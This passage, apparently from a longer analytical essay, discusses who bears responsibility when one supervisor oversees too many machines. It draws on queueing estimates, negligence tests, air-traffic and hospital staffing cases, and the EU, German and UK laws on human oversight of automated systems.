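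Using averages in individual cases can also produce unfair verdicts. Douer and Meyer (2023) note in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that civil cases generally treat whatever is more probable than not as certain. In the earlier example, the supervisor reaches half of her ten robots too late, but her mistakes account for only about a fifth of the late requests. A court that relied on the average alone would clear her every time. If she had seven robots and reached 40 percent of them too late, when 18 percent would be late anyway, her mistakes would account for about 55 percent of the late requests. The same reasoning would then hold her responsible for all of them, including those that nobody could have reached in time.

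A detailed log can be more informative because it records how long each job actually took. Suppose two robots were ahead of robot 7, their repairs took 50 and 60 seconds, and the supervisor took a 40-second break between them. She reached robot 7 after 2 minutes 30 seconds. Without the break, she would have reached it after 1 minute 50 seconds, so the break made her late. If the second repair had taken 95 seconds instead of 60, she would have been late even without the break.

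The log still doesn't settle whether she chose a sensible order. For single events, Douer and Meyer offer a measure of how reasonable a decision was, given what the person knew at the time. If U is the benefit she could expect from the action she chose and U* the benefit she could expect from the best action, the measure is

e^U / e^U*

The score is 1 for the best action and falls towards 0 for worse ones. In one example, an automatic system raises an alarm, but the supervisor has strong evidence that nothing is wrong and ignores it. Given all the evidence, the chance of a real problem is 8 percent. Ignoring the alarm has an expected value of 7.6 points and acting on it −8.4, so ignoring it scores 1. The alarm turns out to be real, but the score stays at 1 because the supervisor could not have known.

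The measure could also apply to the supervisor's choice between robots 4 and 7, with each order of service as a possible action, but the score depends on the units. If the order she chose is $1,000 worse than the best one, it scores 0.37 when we count in thousands of dollars and practically 0 when we count in dollars. Somebody also has to assign dollar values to a worker's foot and a crate. Once those values are fixed, an investigator can use the measure to rank the orders, but not to determine how much blame a bad choice deserves.

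## Who is responsible when one person is given too many machines

With ten warehouse robots and a 2-minute deadline, even a supervisor who makes no mistakes reaches about 39 percent of requests too late. If one of those late requests ends with a worker's foot being crushed, there are four common answers to who is responsible. The first is that overload excuses the supervisor. The second is that she is to blame for an earlier choice, such as taking the job. The third is that whoever gave her ten robots is to blame. The fourth is that nobody is to blame, although somebody still owes the injured worker money. More than one can be right, because they concern different people and different senses of responsibility.

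### Does overload excuse the supervisor?

The argument for excusing the operator is that if two robots were ahead of robot 7 and she worked through them without a pause, she could have reached robot 7 sooner only by abandoning another robot. The main objection is that even if she was overloaded all day, she may have had a free minute when robot 7 requested help.

A recent air accident shows how hard it can be to tell who is responsible. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The air traffic controller had to divide his attention much as the warehouse supervisor does, although pilots were flying both aircraft and he was not supervising machines. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the safety board's analysis. The controller was doing two jobs, one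 for airplanes and one for helicopters, and had between 7 and 12 aircraft to handle in the last 20 minutes before the collision. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots made 29 radio transmissions.

About 20 seconds before the collision, just after an automatic conflict alert, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight and told them to pass behind it. The rules called for a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction, such as to turn or climb. The board concluded that a standard alert to either crew could have allowed that crew to avert the collision. It also said he might have asked a question instead because a question takes less mental effort than an alert and he had little capacity to spare.

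He therefore had time to do the right thing, but perhaps not enough attention. In the repairman model, overload only makes the supervisor start late, but it can also make a real person's work worse. A prompt response in the log therefore does not rule out overload as an excuse. But the excuse needs a limit, or a supervisor with ten robots could use it for every mistake. A reasonable test is whether a trained person with the same load would usually have done better.

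### Blame for an earlier choice

If the supervisor could not have reached robot 7, an investigator can still ask whether, before it called, she could have refused the job, reported that she had too many robots, or put her tasks in a better order. This is the same argument used earlier against the man who became violent when drunk.

The Washington controller told investigators that he felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He thought about asking for a second person to take the helicopters, but then one helicopter left the area and the load seemed manageable. If two more had arrived, he would have asked. By the time he had 12 aircraft, the collision was about 90 seconds away, and a colleague would have needed some of that time to take over.

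This is a weak basis for blaming him. Homendy reports that investigators found nothing in the tower's procedures or training documents on how or when a controller should ask for relief. The maze experiments also showed that people are poor judges of their own limits. A supervisor who has told her employer in writing that ten robots are too many has a much better defence, and the employer can no longer claim ignorance.

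Doing tasks in the wrong order is a better reason for blame, because doing them in the right order takes no extra time. When the conflict alert sounded, the controller's assistant was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The board concluded that she should have been watching the aircraft and could have finished her notes later.

Whether someone deserves blame for accepting the work depends on how easily she could have refused it. If a warehouse worker turns down ten robots, her employer can give them to someone else. A senior surgeon usually has more say over her schedule. Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit (2022) report in *Double trouble with double-booking* that Massachusetts General Hospital paid over $33 million in settlements, without liability, over surgery schedules in which one senior surgeon moved between two operating theatres. A surgeon who agrees to such a schedule has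 a weaker excuse if something goes wrong.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users of AI agents to audit outputs and check for mistakes, but almost nothing helps them do this well. Governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they realistically can. If an employer requires an employee to check but doesn't give her the time or the tools, we can learn very little about her from her failure to do so.

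### The moral crumple zone

People often blame the person nearest to a failure before examining the staffing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that crushes in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

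One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water. They had no direct reading of the water level, and the indicator they relied on was misleading. Early headlines blamed human error. The control room's designers and the managers who had ignored problems with the plant's filters got less attention.

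Certification can have the same effect. Under US rules, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed. In the warehouse, robots 4 and 7 both signalled for help 30 seconds before the accident, and the supervisor could not go to both. An employer who ignored robot 4's signal could argue that robot 7 had worked as designed, so the supervisor who did not come was at fault.

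Elish objects to people blaming the operator and looking no further, but doesn't claim that operators are innocent. The Three Mile Island staff did make the accident worse, and the safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was looking down shortly before the crash. But Uber's software had also misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was disabled while that software was driving.

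The pattern does not appear in every accident. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the accidents had been investigated for months before the public heard about them, and that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. This suggests that an overloaded supervisor is most likely to be blamed when the accident is sudden and public and her screen did show a warning. However, Elish is writing about how the public perceives blame, and courts may decide differently.

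### The employer's foreseeable failures

Someone who chooses how many robots each person supervises can calculate the results in advance. A supervisor with ten robots gets about 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, and even if she makes no mistakes, she starts on nearly 160 of them too late. Two supervisors with five robots each would together start on about 40 too late. No one can predict which requests a supervisor will start on too late, but an employer who assigns ten robots to each person can be certain that there will be many. The best argument for holding the employer responsible is that the employer can change this ratio but the supervisor cannot.

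Late help is not the same as injury, so the employer also has to estimate how often one leads to the other. Suppose one late request in 10,000 injures somebody and the warehouse runs 250 shifts a year. One supervisor with ten robots then means about four injuries a year, and two supervisors with five each mean about one. In a US case of 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

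B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. If a second supervisor costs $60,000 a year and an injury costs $100,000, the employer could spend $60,000 to prevent $300,000 of harm, and refusing to do so is negligent. If only one late request in a million injured anyone, the second supervisor would prevent $3,000 of harm a year, and one supervisor would be enough by this test. The queueing model supplies the number of late requests, but only accident records or tests can supply the rest.

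#### A court that convicted the managers

A Swiss court applied similar reasoning after a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing 71 people. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled the airspace. Only one controller was on duty, and repair work had disabled some of the radar systems. According to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, German investigators primarily blamed human error by the lone controller and the Russian crew, and held Skyguide partly to blame.

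In 2007, eight Skyguide employees stood trial for negligent homicide, and the court convicted four of them, three managers and the leader of the repair project. It found that the collision could have been avoided if two controllers had been on duty, Swissinfo reports. The judge said that staffing the whole centre with one person at night was completely contrary to the principles of air traffic safety, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty*. The managers had blamed the controllers' conduct, but the judge said none of them could use the idea that "another person could have prevented the disaster" as an excuse, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*. Three of the four received 12-month suspended sentences and the fourth a fine of 13,500 Swiss francs, The Independent reports.

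This is the clearest ruling against people who left one worker with too much to do, but it doesn't prove that the court would have cleared the worker. The controller never stood trial because a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in 2004. The controller's colleague, who was on a break when the collision happened, was one of four people the court acquitted, partly because working alone at night was common practice when traffic was light. That practice evidently didn't protect the managers who had allowed it.

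#### Who set the ratio?

In Washington, the tower had enough staff to give the two jobs to separate controllers, but the manager on duty chose to leave both with one person. That controller was handling 12 aircraft. If the jobs had been separated, one controller would have handled seven airplanes and the other five helicopters. The manager told investigators there had been only one helicopter at a time.

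He too had worked under poor conditions. He had been managing the tower for more than two hours without a break, and the rules that limit controllers' working time did not cover him. The board judged that he was probably less alert as a result. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. It lists the high workload of the combined jobs later, among the additional causes. The board's task is to explain accidents, so this order does not settle who is legally liable.

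"The employer" can therefore mean several people, and each may have made a decision that looked reasonable. In the warehouse, the manufacturer may have estimated the neglect time, a manager may have approved the headcount, and a customer may have demanded faster deliveries. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe this "many hands problem" for AI agents, where one company may train the model, another build the agent and a third use it. They argue that requiring the companies to share information does not adequately solve it. A simpler remedy is for the organisation using the machines to name one person who approves how many machines each supervisor is given.

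Employers can also make a stronger argument, that higher ratios have benefits that make some late requests acceptable. *Ethics in the operating room*, a review of the literature on surgery, reports a similar argument for letting surgeons run two theatres at once. Supporters say that more patients get access to the best surgeons and junior surgeons get to practise, while critics fear more complications and a loss of focus. Some of the Washington controllers also preferred the combined job because it saved them from coordinating with a colleague. These benefits are good reasons not to treat every late request as the employer's fault, but an employer who relies on them should be able to show that it compared them with the expected harm.

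### When nobody is to blame

Suppose the employer gives the supervisor only three robots, and she still reaches up to 5 percent of requests too late. If she worked properly and the ratio was sensible, a resulting injury is bad luck, and it would be unfair to blame her or the employer. But the injured worker still has medical bills. In the United States and Germany, accident insurance generally pays employees who are hurt at work without anyone having to prove fault, and in return they usually cannot sue their employer.

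After the Überlingen collision, the courts decided who had to pay separately from who was to blame. In 2006, a year before the managers' trial, a court in Constance held the German state responsible because it had never validly transferred the task of securing its airspace to Switzerland, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). The state could be held responsible even though no German official had chosen how many controllers Skyguide put on the night shift.

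In many US hospitals, one anaesthesiologist covers several operations at once, with a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee in each room. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays for this arrangement for up to four operations at a time. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) compared adult patients at 23 hospitals. The share of patients who died or had a major complication was 5.06 percent when the anaesthesiologist covered more than one and up to two operations on average, and 5.75 percent when the average was more than three and up to four.

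The difference is one extra bad outcome for about every 145 patients. The study was observational, so the heavier coverage may not have caused all of the difference, and one of the researchers says others need to replicate the findings, according to University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*. Even if heavier coverage caused the whole difference, it would account for only 12 percent of the bad outcomes among patients with the heaviest coverage, so any one of those outcomes would probably have happened with lighter coverage too. A court that asks whether the staffing more likely than not caused a patient's injury could therefore reject every claim, even if heavier coverage had harmed many patients. A fund that hospitals pay into according to their staffing ratios could compensate patients without deciding whose injury the staffing caused.

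The main objection to this answer is that an employer could understaff and pay for the resulting injuries. In the earlier warehouse example, a second supervisor costs $60,000 a year and prevents three injuries. If insurance covers all but $10,000 of each injury, the employer saves $30,000 a year by not hiring. It is fair to say that nobody is to blame for the harm that remains at a sensible ratio of machines to supervisors, but an employer that assigns too many machines should not escape blame by paying for the injuries.

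### Three ways of being too late

Which answer fits best depends on why help was late.

If robot 7's request was still in the queue, the log will probably show that the supervisor was working on other robots the whole time, which is her strongest excuse. She may still have to explain why she handled the robots in that order, or why she did not press a button that would have stopped them all. If she has good answers, investigators should examine the ratio of robots to supervisors.

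A problem the supervisor didn't notice looks much worse for her, because she appears to have been doing nothing. Such problems caused most of the waiting in the 2008 four-drone experiment. People also take longer to notice problems under a heavy load, so the employer may be responsible for part of the delay. In the invented example used earlier, a stopped robot goes unnoticed for an average of half a minute with five robots and 2 minutes with ten. If a supervisor with ten robots took 3 minutes, about half a minute would have been normal even with five, and the extra robots would typically add another minute and a half. Only the last minute suggests that she was slower than others would have been, and it may be chance. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events, depending on the event. If a supervisor has only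 30 seconds to notice a problem, missing it is therefore weak evidence that she was careless.

When one robot in a group causes harm, blame depends on whether the fault lay in the order or in the robot. In the earlier case, a hundred robots carry out a single order to move to another aisle, and robot 73 injures someone. If the aisle was full of people and the operator's screen showed them, she is to blame for the order. If the order was sensible and robot 73 had a faulty sensor, she could have prevented the injury only by watching that robot, which was probably not possible while she supervised ninety-nine others. The blame then belongs to whoever left the individual robots without anyone to watch them, or to the manufacturer. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that where an organisation has not assigned responsibility to roles in advance, blame for a drone swarm's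 mistakes tends to fall on the operator closest to it. Software has also filtered and ranked what that operator sees.

### What the law requires

None of the three main European laws on the subject contains a maximum number of machines per person.

| Law | Maximum per person | Who pays for an injury |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Other laws decide |
| German Road Traffic Act | None | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault |
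| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | None in the Act | The insurer first, under an earlier Act |

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it. They must be able to monitor it, overrule it, and stop it in a safe state. The only number in the article is a minimum of two people, who must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

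The deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support, but it can decide how to organise its own resources. A lawyer could argue that someone with forty systems to watch lacks the necessary support. No court has had to decide this, because the duties do not apply yet.

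The European Union postponed these duties in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The same amendment moved machinery to a list of products to which Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. Cars were already on that list. The duties will therefore not directly protect the supervisor of ten warehouse robots or a robotaxi company's remote assistants, although separate product rules may include similar requirements.

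They may not help much with AI agents either. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The Act also leaves compensation to other laws, so a company may be fined for breaching Article 26, but the fine does not settle who must compensate the victim.

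#### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided that a person called the technical supervisor can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. Their main duties begin when the vehicle signals, for example, that it needs approval for a manoeuvre or that someone must deactivate it.

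Under German law, a supervisor must carry out some of these duties *unverzüglich*, meaning without culpable delay. This standard is more favorable to an overloaded supervisor than a fixed time limit would be, because her delay was arguably not culpable if she was already dealing with another vehicle's emergency. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must ensure that the supervision takes place, so it would then have to explain why nobody else was available.

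Of the three laws, Germany's comes closest to separating compensation from fault. The keeper also owes compensation for injuries the vehicle causes, whether or not anyone was at fault, with an exception for events such as natural disasters. The technical supervisor is personally liable only if at fault, and the keeper must take out insurance that covers this liability.

#### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

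Under the UK law, a licensed company rather than a named person will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a responsible user in the vehicle. The Act sets no staffing ratio and leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured vehicle injures someone while driving itself, the insurer compensates them and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for companies to give regulators false or misleading safety information, and senior managers can be liable too. An operator that lied about how many vehicles each employee could safely handle might commit an offence, even though the Act sets no limit on that number.

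### Should fan-out be a legal limit?

A lawmaker might use fan-out as a legal limit on how many machines one person can supervise. An employer would be liable for any accident that happened while a supervisor was over the limit, and supervisors would know when to refuse another machine. The Washington controller had no such guidance, so he had to judge his own workload while he was busy.

Fan-out leaves a supervisor no time to spare. The warehouse figure of ten falls to about six once the equation includes waits, and to three if the supervisor must reach 95 percent of requests in time. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Choosing among them means deciding how much harm to accept, which an engineer cannot do for the lawmaker.

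The evidence behind the equations is also thin. The main tests of fan-out and its correction for waits were short simulations with eight and twelve participants, where crashes could not hurt anyone. A court could reasonably use these studies to support the claim that waits grow steeply as a supervisor gets busier, but not to set the legal limit at six machines rather than seven.

Any fixed limit would also change how employers and supervisors behave, because both could use it to avoid blame. If the limit were ten, an employer with nine robots per person could say it had obeyed the law, even if the robots were unreliable and tended to stop at the same time. The employer could also commission the tests itself and choose an easy building for them. A supervisor with eleven robots could say that nothing she did mattered, even if she had ignored a robot's request for help when she was free.

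#### What hospitals have learned about ratios

Anaesthesia has some of the same problems. According to Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, the number of operating rooms one anaesthesiologist can supervise depends on how likely several patients are to reach a critical stage at once, and on whether a colleague can cover. Most hospitals start many of the day's first operations together, so lapses in supervision peaked before 8 a.m. Going from two rooms per person to three had a large effect on lapses at that hour, so a ratio that is reasonable later in the morning can be dangerous at half past seven. Epstein and Dexter suggest staggering the first operations or adding staff at the start of the day.

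Abouleish and Stead replied that in practice teams sometimes delay an operation until the anaesthesiologist is free, and that colleagues cover for one another. This is a good objection to counting every overlap as a lapse. It also explains why a high ratio may be tolerable in a hospital, where a patient who is not yet under anaesthetic can safely wait, but not in a warehouse, where a robot rolling towards someone needs immediate attention.

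A maximum number of machines per person can be useful if it does not replace judgement. Clarkson College's *Supervision of Nurse Anesthesia Residents* allows no more than two trainees per supervisor, apart from brief exceptions such as life-threatening emergencies. Within that limit, the ratio must also depend on the difficulty of the procedure, the patient's condition, and the experience of the trainee and instructor. A warehouse rule could similarly set a maximum and require fewer robots per supervisor when the robots are new or people are working nearby.

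#### Fan-out as evidence

Fan-out and the queueing models are more useful as evidence than as a limit. An employer that assigns one person far more machines than the calculated fan-out should have to explain why it thought the work was possible. If the number is below the fan-out, an injured person could still show that too many requests were answered late. In both cases, the supervisor's conduct would remain a separate question.

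This works only if employers keep records. In June 2024 the Washington tower stopped requiring a written reason for combining the two jobs, so investigators could not find out why they were combined on the day of the collision. The NTSB has since recommended that towers log every such decision with a reason, and that their managers get a tool for assessing risk. A warehouse could similarly record how many late requests it expects at the chosen ratio and who approved that ratio. Courts would also have to treat a missing calculation as a fault, or an employer who never worked out the 160 late requests per shift would be better off than one who did.
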